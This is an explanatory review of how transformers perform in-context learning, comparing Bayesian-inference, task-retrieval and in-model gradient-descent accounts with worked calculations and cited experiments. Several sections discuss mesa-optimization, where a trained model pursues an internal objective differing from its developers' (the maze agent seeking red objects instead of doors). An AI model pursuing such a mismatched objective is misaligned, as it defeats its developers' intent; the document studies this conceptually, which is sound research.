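# In-context learning as Bayesian inference or task retrieval, and what this means for mesa-optimization

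## In-context learning, Bayesian inference and mesa-optimization

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Large language models acquire this ability even though their basic training consists only of predicting the next piece of a text. Researchers disagree about how it works. Some think the model runs an optimization algorithm on the examples, adjusting an internal guess until it fits them. Others think the model infers which task the examples come from, or retrieves a skill already stored during training. The answer matters for AI safety because a trained model that runs its own optimization may be a mesa-optimizer, whose objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

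*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies prompts made of short lines, each a sentence followed by an arrow and a made-up label, with the label missing from the last line. The labelled lines are called demonstrations, and the unlabelled line is the query. In one such prompt of a dozen lines, a complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter is labelled "bar", and a remark about a gorgeous evening with old friends is labelled "foo". The query is "I would not go back to that place", and language models with three to four billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) answer "bar". Their training didn't teach them that "foo" means a pleasant evening, so they must pick up the pairing from the prompt.

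Demonstrations also help when the answers come from training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on trivia questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. It answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. They described this kind of adaptation as the inner loop of meta-learning, which trains a system across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones. A slow outer loop changes the weights during training, and a fast inner loop adapts to the task at hand.

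"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" uses the term "in-context learning" without taking a position on whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognizes a pattern from its training, and suggests that the answer may vary by task. Unscrambling words and using an invented word seemed to be newly learned from the prompt. Translation had to be learned in training, because a few dozen sentence pairs aren't enough to learn French.

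### What happens in a forward pass

These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this process as a running sum in which each layer adds two increments to the vector at every position, one from attention and one from a small feed-forward network that works on that position alone.

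Attention is the part that moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies each position's vector by learned matrices to produce a key and a value, and it produces a query vector for the position it is currently updating. (This is a second use of the word "query", unrelated to the unlabelled line of the prompt.) The head compares that query vector with the keys of the current and earlier positions and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by a function called softmax. It then returns the weighted average of the values:

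output at position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · valueⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(queryᵢ · keyⱼ)

In the foo/bar prompt, this lets the final position use information from every earlier label. After the last layer, a read-out step converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. The whole computation, from input to probabilities, is called a forward pass.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a huge body of text. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the activations, the vectors computed during the forward pass, differ from one prompt to another. The activations must therefore hold whatever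 the model learns from demonstrations in the prompt. Suitably chosen attention weights can reproduce a step of gradient descent inside the activations, and the optimization account builds on that construction.

### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive

The inference accounts instead assume that an unobserved rule or source, called the latent task, generated the demonstrations, and that the model must infer which one.

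Suppose the foo/bar prompt has only two possible latent tasks. The sentiment rule labels unpleasant sentences "bar" and pleasant ones "foo". The food rule labels sentences about food "bar" and all others "foo". Whichever rule applies, each label has a 90% chance of following it and a 10% chance of being the other label. Before seeing any demonstration, a reader might assign a prior probability of 0.8 to the sentiment rule and 0.2 to the food rule.

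The soup complaint labelled "bar" and the pleasant evening labelled "foo" fit both rules equally well, so the rules' probabilities remain 0.8 and 0.2. These are now the posterior probabilities, meaning those that take the demonstrations into account. The rules disagree about the query, which is unpleasant but does not mention food. The posterior predictive averages their predictions, weighting each by its posterior probability, so "bar" gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A third demonstration, praise for a cake with the label "foo", would change the posterior, because the sentiment rule gives this label a probability of 0.9 and the food rule only 0.1. Multiplying these by the old probabilities and rescaling so that the results sum to 1 raises the sentiment rule's probability to about 0.97, and the probability of "bar" for the query rises to about 0.88.

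In general form,

p(output | prompt) = Σ over tasks of p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, write the same average as an integral over what they call latent concepts. They point out that when the posterior concentrates on a single concept, averaging amounts to selecting that concept. Bayesian inference then comes close to task retrieval, in which the model uses demonstrations to select a mapping already stored in its weights.

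Bayesian inference and task retrieval are still worth distinguishing. When the prior covers only a short list of familiar tasks, inference can only choose from the list or blend its entries. But a prior can also cover a continuous range of tasks, nearly all of which the model has never encountered, and inference then produces something that looks much like learning. We therefore can't tell much about what a Bayesian model can do without knowing its prior. Even the arbitrary labels in the foo/bar prompt are consistent with inference, because a prior might include the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant sentences and give equal probability to either assignment of the two labels.

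### What makes a system an optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for those with low loss, and so is a chess program that compares lines of play. When training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, the training process is called the base optimizer and the trained model the mesa-optimizer. Developers choose the base objective but don't specify the mesa-objective, which is whatever internal criterion happened to do well in training.

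The safety worry follows from that gap. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward in those mazes, so the reward cannot be used to distinguish the two goals. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to reach red things would navigate just as skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

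Their definition concerns a system's internal structure, and they stress that behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no algorithm and compares no options. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap. Filan introduced the example earlier, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, and gives the researcher Abram Demski at least half the credit for it. Similarly, training optimizes an ordinary image classifier for low error, but the classifier generally does no optimizing itself. Asking which objective a system's behaviour maximizes doesn't help either, because every system's behaviour maximizes some objective. For example, the cap maximizes an objective that awards 1 for whatever the cap does and 0 for anything else.

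This is a demanding standard for in-context learning. A model whose errors shrink as the prompt grows behaves as though it were minimizing error, but so would many systems that do no search. To count as a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense, the model would need some kind of candidates inside the forward pass and a represented score for choosing between them. The obvious choice of score is a loss on the demonstrations, called the in-context objective.

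There is also an argument for expecting training to produce optimizers at all. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let the base optimizer have P bits to spend, and let the environment contain N situations that each call for a different policy. Building a model that can apply x bits of search on the spot costs f(x) bits. The remainder goes into tuning the model for the N situations separately, so each situation receives

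(P − f(x)) / N + x

One more bit of on-the-spot search adds 1 to this total and subtracts only the extra effort of building it divided by N. When N is large, the gain exceeds the loss, so more search is better. The argument is suggestive for language models, because training on the whole internet covers a great many situations, but the assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy fits them badly. A model that can tell pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones can reuse that skill under any pair of labels. The four-line model also makes many questionable simplifications, as its inventors acknowledge.

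In 2019 they also acknowledged that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, and that this and the difficulty of interpreting neural networks made it hard to judge whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer. Their own definition depends mostly on the terms "search" and "explicitly represented", neither of which is precise.

Meta-learning seemed to them closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other machine learning research at the time. They named two examples, both of which used recurrent networks (networks that carry an internal state from one step to the next). One was a method called RL². According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network's weights change only once every several episodes on a task, while its internal state adapts continuously during those episodes.

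The other example is *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). In its simplest experiment, a network played a slot-machine game with two arms, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. Each episode had new probabilities and lasted 100 pulls. At each pull, the network received its last action, the resulting reward and the trial number. After 20,000 training episodes, the experimenters froze the weights and ran 300 more episodes. The network still learned within each episode which arm to prefer. The best runs lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, and somewhat more than the Gittins index, the Bayes-optimal strategy. Without the reward signal, performance fell to chance.

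Wang and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to implement a reinforcement learning procedure separate from the one that trained it. That seems right, but a learning procedure is not necessarily an optimizer in the 2019 sense. In this game, the best next pull depends only on each arm's wins and losses so far and the number of pulls left. A large enough lookup table from those counts to actions could play perfectly and adapt within every episode without ever scoring one option against another. Hubinger and colleagues report the result cautiously, as something the experimenters "claim".

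*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes recurrent meta-learners of this kind in Bayesian terms, as approximations to the Bayes-optimal policy, provided that the network is expressive enough and training finds the best solution. The two competing interpretations of in-context learning in transformers therefore already applied to the systems that were closest to mesa-optimization in 2019.

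### One prompt, four predictors

A small calculation shows how the readings can overlap. The task is to predict y from x, where y = wx plus noise and the slope w is unknown. The demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is x = 3. Most people would answer 6, but none of the following four predictors outputs 6.

**Retrieval from a stored list.** Suppose the model's weights store two tasks, w = 1 and w = −1, with equal prior probability, and the noise has variance 1. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for the best prediction under such a prior. It averages the stored slopes, weighting each by exp(−S/2), where S is the slope's summed squared error on the demonstrations. The slope 1 misses the two targets by 1 and 2, so S = 5. The slope −1 misses by 3 and 6, so S = 45.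 The slope 1 therefore gets e²⁰ times as much weight, a factor of nearly half a billion, so the average is almost exactly 1 and the prediction is 3. A Bayesian predictor like this one, whose prior covers only the training tasks, is called a memorizing predictor.

**One step of gradient descent.** Gradient descent starts from w = 0, and the loss is half the summed squared error, ½Σ(wx − y)². Its gradient is Σ(wx − y)x, which at w = 0 equals −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. A step with learning rate 0.1 moves w to 1, so the prediction is again 3.

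**Bayesian inference over all slopes.** This predictor replaces the list of two slopes with a standard normal prior, a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1. The posterior is another bell curve, with mean Σxy / (Σx² + 1) = 10/6, so the prediction is 5. If the training tasks come from the same bell curve as the prior, this is the generalizing predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution they are drawn from.

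**Ridge regression** adds a penalty on large slopes, here ½w², to the loss and finds the exact minimum. The derivative of the penalized loss, 6w − 10, is zero at w = 10/6, so the prediction is again 5.

Now double the targets, so that the demonstrations are (1, 4) and (2, 8), and ask about x = 3 again.

| Predictor | Prediction from (1, 2), (2, 4) | Prediction from (1, 4), (2, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from w = 1 and w = −1 | 3 | 3 |
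| One gradient step from w = 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Bayesian, standard normal prior | 5 | 10 |
| Full minimization of the penalized loss | 5 | 10 |

Retrieval and a gradient step produce indistinguishable outputs on the original demonstrations but different outputs on the new ones, which have a slope of 4, far outside the stored list. Retrieval can only return the nearest stored slope, while the gradient step responds to the larger targets. Testing a model on tasks it cannot have stored can therefore show that a pure retrieval account is wrong.

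It does not separate the last two rows, which would agree on any set of demonstrations. The penalized loss is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability, so minimizing it finds the peak of the posterior, which for a bell curve is also the mean. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) extends this to any number of input dimensions. With a normal prior and normal noise, the Bayesian predictor has the same form as ridge regression, with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. The paper compares a transformer with textbook algorithms partly by the squared difference between their predictions, which depends only on the outputs and not on how they were computed.

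Other pairs of predictors can be told apart only by certain changes to the demonstrations. With a learning rate of 1/6 instead of 0.1, a single gradient step predicts 5 and then 10, exactly as the Bayesian predictor does, and the two will keep agreeing if only the targets change. Changing the inputs can reveal a difference. Given only the demonstration (1, 2), the gradient step predicts 1 for x = 3, while the Bayesian predictor predicts 3.

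The prediction also depends on the number of steps. Gradient descent on the penalized loss at rate 0.1 predicts 3 after one step, then 4.2, 4.68 and 4.87, approaching 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the first step from zero and ridge regression as separate targets that a transformer might compute, and in this example repeated descent leads from the first to the second. A network could also compute the weight 10/6 with a single division, which gives the prediction of 5 that descent approaches. Repeated descent at least resembles a search guided by an objective, whereas the division compares no candidates.

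## The evidence that transformers optimize a loss in context

According to the optimization account, a trained transformer assembles a small training set from its prompt, fits an internal model to it by reducing an in-context objective, and uses that model to predict. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, tested this idea on linear regression and proposed it as a general hypothesis about transformers trained to predict sequences, including language models. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended the work to transformers trained only to predict the next item of a sequence, as language models are. They call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer. If they are right, ordinary next-token training can produce mesa-optimization without anyone setting up a meta-learning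 task.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

In the 2023 setting, the prompt is a sequence of vectors s₁, s₂, …, and a hidden matrix turns each vector into the next, apart from some noise. The in-context objective is the squared error of a guess Φ at that matrix, summed over the transitions so far:

L(Φ) = ½ Σₖ ‖sₖ₊₁ − Φsₖ‖², for k from 1 to t − 1

One step of gradient descent from an initial guess Φ₀, with learning rate η, produces a new matrix. Multiplying the current vector sₜ by that matrix gives the prediction

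Φ₀sₜ + η Σₖ (sₖ₊₁ − Φ₀sₖ)(sₖ · sₜ)

Each past transition contributes Φ₀'s error on it, weighted by the dot product of the transition's starting vector and the current vector. Attention also computes a weighted sum over past positions. Proposition 1 of the 2023 paper shows that linear attention, which omits the softmax and uses the raw products of queries and keys as weights, can compute the same sum.

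The construction needs tokens that separately store the initial prediction Φ₀sₜ, the current vector sₜ and the previous vector sₜ₋₁. At each position, the query is the current vector and the key is the previous vector, which is the input of the transition from sₜ₋₁ to sₜ. The value is η times the error that Φ₀ made on that transition. The head adds its weighted sum of values to the initial prediction, which gives the prediction after one gradient step.

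In the one-dimensional sequence 1, 2, 4, the transitions are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the same pairs as the demonstrations in the earlier comparison of four predictors. With Φ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the keys are 1 and 2, the values are 0.2 and 0.4, and the query is 4. The output is 0.2 × (1 × 4) + 0.4 × (2 × 4) = 4. The gradient step in the earlier comparison reached a slope of 1, which gives the same prediction. The next term of the sequence is 8, so one step leaves the prediction well short. The layer computes the slope's product with the current input without computing the slope itself or the loss.

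### How further layers approach least squares

Stacking copies of this layer does not give ordinary repeated gradient descent. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the earlier positions correct their errors using estimates based on less data, and the resulting algorithm is biased and slow. Proposition 2 takes another route. It adds a penalty on large matrices, ‖Φ‖²/(2λ), which turns the problem into ridge regression. The exact minimizer then predicts

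(Σₖ sₖ₊₁sₖᵀ) A⁻¹sₜ, where A = Σₖ sₖsₖᵀ + I/λ

The vector A⁻¹sₜ is called the preconditioned input, because preconditioning rescales a problem so that gradient descent needs fewer steps. It is hard to compute because attention has no operation for inverting a matrix. The extra layers approximate it by starting from an estimate r and repeatedly applying r ← r + α(sₜ − Ar). Attention can compute the product of Σₖ sₖsₖᵀ with r if the keys and values both hold past vectors and the query holds r. A final layer then takes one gradient step from zero, as in Proposition 1, with r in place of sₜ.

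In the example, with λ = 1, A is 1² + 2² + 1 = 6, and the preconditioned input is 4/6, or about 0.667. Starting from r = 0 with α = 0.1, the first three layers give r = 0.4, 0.56 and 0.624. The final step multiplies r by 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, so the predictions are 4, 5.6 and 6.24, approaching 6.67. Gradient descent on the penalized loss would produce the same predictions, although these layers refine the input rather than the slope. The published construction starts from r = sₜ and can add a momentum term to speed up convergence. The error shrinks with each layer, and in the limit of many layers the transformer minimizes the penalized loss.

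Such constructions prove only that suitable weights exist, and several quite different sets of weights are suitable. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a fixed number of transformer layers can take a gradient step on one demonstration, and that a fixed number can also update the exact ridge regression solution to include one more demonstration. The second method needs longer vectors, whose length grows with the square of the input dimension. We have to examine trained models to learn which of these algorithms, if any, training finds.

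### What trained models compute

A single linear layer closely matches gradient descent. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues trained one on regression tasks with ten demonstrations and ten input dimensions, drawing new tasks at every training step. On 10,000 further tasks, its predictions were almost the same as those of one gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate. They also compared the weights, which is much better evidence than agreement between outputs alone. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the hand-built ones, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse together.

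The evidence is less clear for models with more layers. Trained models with two and five layers performed better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps. They were well described by GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to even out the curvature of the loss. For the five-layer model, the researchers had to tune a separate learning rate and transformation strength for each layer, and simply averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss. Models with softmax attention also resembled the construction, though less closely than linear ones.

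Akyürek and colleagues trained standard transformers on similar regression problems without noise and found that the best-fitting algorithm changed with depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was poor in absolute terms. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to ordinary least squares, which has no penalty. With noise added to the demonstrations, a 16-layer model behaved like ridge regression with the penalty that is Bayes-optimal for that amount of noise. They also trained probes, small networks that predict a given quantity from a model's activations. The probes could recover the sum of each input times its output around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12, the order in which a least-squares procedure would compute them. But the probes had to be nonlinear, whereas the constructions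 store these quantities linearly.

The 2023 experiments used synthetic dynamical systems instead of regression prompts. In the simplest system, a random orthogonal matrix moves the state forward and the model sees the whole state. In a partially observed version, the model sees only a lower-dimensional projection of the state. A nonlinear version passes the state through a fixed neural network before applying the matrix. Each sequence has its own new matrix, so a model cannot do well by memorizing one.

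von Oswald and colleagues first looked for the paired tokens that their theory requires. They gave a seven-layer softmax transformer one observation per token and tried to decode earlier observations from the output of its first attention layer. After training, a linear probe recovered the previous observation almost perfectly. On partially observed systems the probe could reach several steps back, which fits the theory, because the model then needs a stretch of past observations to make up for the hidden part of the state. The first layer had in effect put together a training set of inputs and targets.

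Linear probes decoded the next observation more accurately in deeper layers and with longer context. This is weak evidence, since almost any network that builds up its prediction gradually would show the same pattern. The preconditioned input also became easier to decode, which is stronger evidence because Proposition 2 requires that vector and many other methods do not. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. A stronger test would be to alter the decoded vector and check whether the prediction changes as the theory implies.

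The errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers also fell with more context in almost exactly the same way as those of three and seven steps of the Proposition 2 algorithm, whose settings the researchers had tuned for accuracy, not for resemblance to the transformers. The researchers also considered another possible mechanism, the induction head, which is an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what followed them. With continuous vectors, this amounts to finding the most similar past observations, which requires a sharply peaked softmax. But when the input dimension was high enough, the researchers could replace any one softmax layer after the first with a linear imitation, with little effect on performance. This is evidence against a nearest-match explanation for these tasks.

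I think the most distinctive evidence is a mistake that the transformers share with least squares. After training on dynamical systems, the transformers received ordinary regression prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, and so on. A model that pairs every token with the next one will learn from the genuine pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), but also from the spurious pair (y₁, x₂). The transformers' errors rose briefly before they fell, and least squares fitted to the same contaminated set of pairs produced a similar error curve.

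Finally, the team designed a "mesa-layer", an attention layer that solves the regularized least-squares problem exactly. A network with one softmax attention layer and one mesa-layer outperformed the seven-layer transformers on the synthetic tasks. The researchers count this in favour of their theory, because standard transformers approached this network's performance as they got deeper. But least squares is close to the best possible method for these tasks, so any sufficiently good predictor would approach its performance. Adding a least-squares solver would also help a transformer that had no internal solver.

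### When training finds a gradient step

Several proofs address whether training leads to these solutions. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, studied linear attention trained on random regression tasks. They proved that, for one layer, the weights that minimize the training loss implement one step of preconditioned gradient descent, with a different step size for each direction of the input. With many demonstrations, the preconditioner approaches the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, and with few, the steps are smaller. The weights store these step sizes, so the in-context algorithm already contains information about the training distribution. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) also characterizes the optimum for one linear layer, under a different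 data distribution.

For general deeper models, Ahn and colleagues proved only that certain critical points of the loss (points where its gradient is zero) correspond to preconditioned gradient descent. The loss can have other critical points, and the theorem does not establish which one training reaches. In their experiments, three-layer models did reach the predicted weights.

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) analyzed how one linear attention layer changes as it is trained to predict sequences of the form xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ. They assumed that W is diagonal and changes only the phase of each coordinate, and that the layer's weights start in a convenient diagonal form. If the coordinates of the first vector are independent with mean zero and well-behaved moments, training converges to a layer that implements exactly one step of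 gradient descent on the least-squares loss.

That gradient step can still predict badly. When the first vector comes from a normal distribution, the layer's prediction averages only one fifth of the correct value, however long the context. One gradient step multiplies each coordinate of the correct answer by the learned step size times that coordinate's squared magnitude, so no single step size suits both large and small coordinates. For a coordinate x with variance σ², training settles on a step size of E[x⁴]/E[x⁶] = 3σ⁴/15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²). Multiplying this by the average squared magnitude, σ², gives the factor of 1/5. The method succeeds if the first vector has a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size, because one step size is then enough.

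Changing the starting vector can also change the learned algorithm. Zheng and colleagues proved that if every sequence starts from a vector of ones, the trained layer does not perform plain gradient descent on this loss. Their simulations suggest that it performs preconditioned gradient descent instead. So even a one-layer transformer learns plain gradient descent only on some training data, and learning it does not guarantee good predictions.

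Recent work extends the account beyond squared error. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) applies it to a standard classification method. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) applies it to data from a mixture of unobserved components, using mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent. The second task requires inferring something hidden, so the two accounts overlap here too.

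### Building the optimizer in

Later work applied the mesa-layer to text instead of synthetic sequences. In *MESANET*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to a billion parameters, replacing softmax attention with a version of the layer that could be trained efficiently. At each position, the layer fits a linear map from keys to values by minimizing a regularized squared error over the whole context, giving older tokens less weight. It uses the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that can stop once the error is small enough. A model trained with 30 solver steps performed equally well with an average of about 9 when the solver could stop early on each problem.

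The billion-parameter MesaNet predicted text about as well as a transformer with the same overall design and training data. It was better at unscrambling words from 100 demonstrations (10.1% correct against 7.0%) but worse at translation from demonstrations and at recalling information from the context (41.8% against 52.3%). MesaNet probably recalls less because it compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, while a transformer keeps them all available.

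So solving least-squares problems inside a network is useful for modelling language. But MesaNet has the solver built in, so it cannot show that an ordinary transformer learns one. As von Oswald and colleagues note, training in MesaNet determines the objectives, by shaping the keys and values that the layer must fit, but does not discover the optimizer.

### From synthetic sequences to language models

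Two gaps affect how far the 2022 and 2023 findings carry over to language models. One is between showing that a transformer's weights can implement an algorithm and showing that a trained model uses it. Researchers have matched the weights of a single linear layer to gradient descent, but deeper models are harder to interpret. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues compressed each head of a trained six-layer linear model from 3,200 parameters to 16 with almost no loss of performance. They still could not connect the resulting formula exactly to Proposition 2, so they turned to probes. A deep softmax transformer might follow their algorithm, or another that computes similar intermediate quantities.

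The other gap is between the synthetic training data and text. The synthetic sequences consist of continuous vectors, lack the deep hierarchical structure of language, and were chosen so that least squares would work well. Least squares may not work as well on text, and only tests on pretrained language models can establish whether they behave like gradient descent. Each synthetic sequence also has a new hidden matrix, so the model has no stored solution to retrieve. These experiments can show that a transformer can fit something new, but not what it does when the same tasks recur during training, as translation and sentiment do in text. The experiments also do not count against Bayesian inference, since the 2023 paper describes its learned algorithm as finding the most probable matrix under the correct prior.

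## Why next-token training favours inferring a latent task

The predictor that minimizes next-token loss behaves as though it were inferring latent tasks, even though the loss contains no term for them. If each training sequence comes from a task drawn from a prior, the posterior predictive has the lowest possible expected log loss. Ortega, Wang and colleagues derived this for networks with a memory in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), and the argument holds for any model that predicts each token from the tokens before it.

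### The predictor with the lowest expected loss

Suppose that a source generates every training sequence in two stages. It picks a task θ with probability P(θ), and then produces a sequence x with probability P(x | θ). The model receives the tokens but not the task. If the model gives the whole sequence probability q(x), then

expected loss = − Σ over θ and x of P(θ) P(x | θ) log q(x)

The logarithm doesn't depend on the task, so we can sum over tasks first. This leaves −Σ P(x) log q(x), where P(x) is the probability of sequence x in training, averaged over tasks. By a standard result of information theory, this is smallest when q equals P.

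The best predictor is therefore a mixture of all the tasks, weighted by the prior. Although the prior weights are fixed, the mixture's next-token predictions adapt to the context. Dividing the probability of a sequence by the probability of the same sequence without its last token gives the posterior predictive, which weights each task by its probability given the earlier tokens.

Feder and Urbanke's *Learning Source Structure* (2026) uses coin tosses as its simplest case. Half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Of the sequences that begin with heads, 80% come from the first coin, so heads follows in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. A model that learns this frequency outputs the posterior predictive, even though the training data don't label which coin produced each sequence. Ortega and colleagues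 describe the data as already filtered by Bayes' rule, because the training sequences that share a beginning are a sample from the posterior.

Feder and Urbanke show that any prediction other than the Bayesian one raises the expected loss by exactly the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the Bayesian prediction to the model's own. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and it is zero only when the predictions agree. After one toss of heads, the expected loss is about 0.06 bits higher for a model that commits to the more likely coin and predicts 0.8, and about 0.10 bits higher for a model that ignores the toss and predicts 0.5. Training therefore penalizes both ignoring the evidence and settling on one task too soon.

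Having to infer the task adds only a limited amount to a predictor's total loss. The mixture gives every sequence at least P(θ) times the probability that task θ gives it, so the total extra loss is at most log₂(1/P(θ)) bits, however long the sequence. This bound is one bit for the two coins and about 20 bits for a task with a prior probability of one in a million. Rare tasks need more evidence, but the average extra loss per token still goes to zero as the sequence gets longer.

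Feder and Urbanke measured how much a learned prior improves prediction. They trained one small transformer on the two coins and another on coins whose bias was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, then tested both models on sequences from the two coins. Over 256 predictions, the first model's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the corresponding exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

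Text loosely fits the two-stage description, since a document usually keeps the same author, language and subject throughout, and each of these helps to predict what follows. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) counts both an abstract style and the weights of a regression problem as possible latents, so the hidden matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments also count. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* about non-ergodic sources, where no single sequence shows everything the source can produce. Models trained on such sources must adapt to the context to predict well, and their performance on a task depends on the whole collection of tasks in pretraining.

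Training data can separate into tasks without anyone intending it. Ortega and colleagues consider a learner with finite memory trained on one endless stream of data. Some memory state must keep recurring, and the stretches between its recurrences act like separate training sequences, each with its own latent task. They call this spontaneous meta-learning. Designers cannot easily control what such a system learns to learn, and the paper describes the possible side effects as an open problem in AI safety.

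### What the result assumes

The derivation identifies the best predictor but does not show that training finds it. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training does so.

The model also needs enough capacity. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and a model cannot store a separate prediction for each. The task becomes manageable when many histories lead to the same prediction. For a coin, only the numbers of heads and tails matter, so heads-tails and tails-heads can share a memory state. A summary that preserves everything relevant to future predictions is called a sufficient statistic, and for some tasks it is much more complicated than a pair of counts.

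The training loss favours the exact Bayesian predictor, but transformers with too little capacity and training can fall well short of it, as one of Feder and Urbanke's harder sources shows. Each of the source's 16 token labels stands for a pair of hidden coordinates, and each coordinate follows its own Markov chain, a process in which the next value depends only on the current one. The assignment of labels to pairs changes with every sequence, so a good predictor must infer it from the tokens. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor's loss was 0.038 bits per token higher than that of a predictor with access to the true parameters. The excess was 0.143 and 0.134 bits for two-layer transformers, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reduced it to 0.040 bits.

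Training data are also finite, which affects the prior a model learns. If the same few tasks keep recurring, the predictor that memorizes them has the lowest training loss. Experiments that vary the number of tasks can test whether models make the same predictions as this memorizing predictor.

The last assumption, that prompts resemble the training data, is the hardest to defend for language models. The KL penalty is an average over the training distribution, so a sequence that almost never occurs there contributes almost nothing to it. A model can therefore come very close to the minimum loss and still predict badly on that sequence. A few-shot prompt can be such a sequence, because few documents consist of a dozen unrelated sentences with arrows and made-up labels.

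### Prompts that join unrelated examples

Xie and colleagues address this mismatch by modelling pretraining documents as drawn from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves randomly through unobserved states, each of which emits a token. In their setup, a latent concept fixes the probabilities of moving between states, and each document uses a single concept throughout.

Their example is the short biography, which typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt might read "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". The biography concept predicts the move from name to nationality within each demonstration, but the jump from a nationality to a new name between demonstrations is improbable in a biography. These jumps make the whole prompt improbable even under the correct concept, and they could in principle favour a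 wrong one.

Whether they do depends on how the odds change with each demonstration. After n demonstrations, the likelihood of a wrong concept θ relative to the correct concept θ* is exp(n · r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. The wrong concept fades away if r is negative. For long prompts the proof establishes that

r < −(KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ) + ε_start + ε_delim

Here k is the number of tokens in a demonstration, and KLⱼ measures how strongly the j-th token favours the correct concept over θ on average. The two error terms bound the effect of the mismatch, one for the unusual way each demonstration starts and the other for the delimiter, such as a line break, between demonstrations. The correct concept is distinguishable if, for every wrong concept θ, the sum of the KL terms exceeds the two error terms combined.

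Suppose the tokens of a demonstration favour the correct concept by 3 units of log-likelihood and the errors total at most 2. Each further demonstration then shrinks the odds of the wrong concept by a factor of at least e on average, so ten shrink them about 22,000-fold. If the errors total 4, the bound no longer guarantees that the odds shrink.

Under this condition, the most probable output becomes the best possible answer as the number of demonstrations grows (Theorem 1). The theorem covers only which output ranks first, so the model's probabilities can remain wrong. Longer demonstrations help because the errors arise once per demonstration, while evidence accumulates over its tokens. The inputs are evidence as well as the labels. For example, a list of famous people already suggests biographies. Two further theorems cover concepts too similar to distinguish. These concepts also lead to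 similar predictions, and the bound on the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

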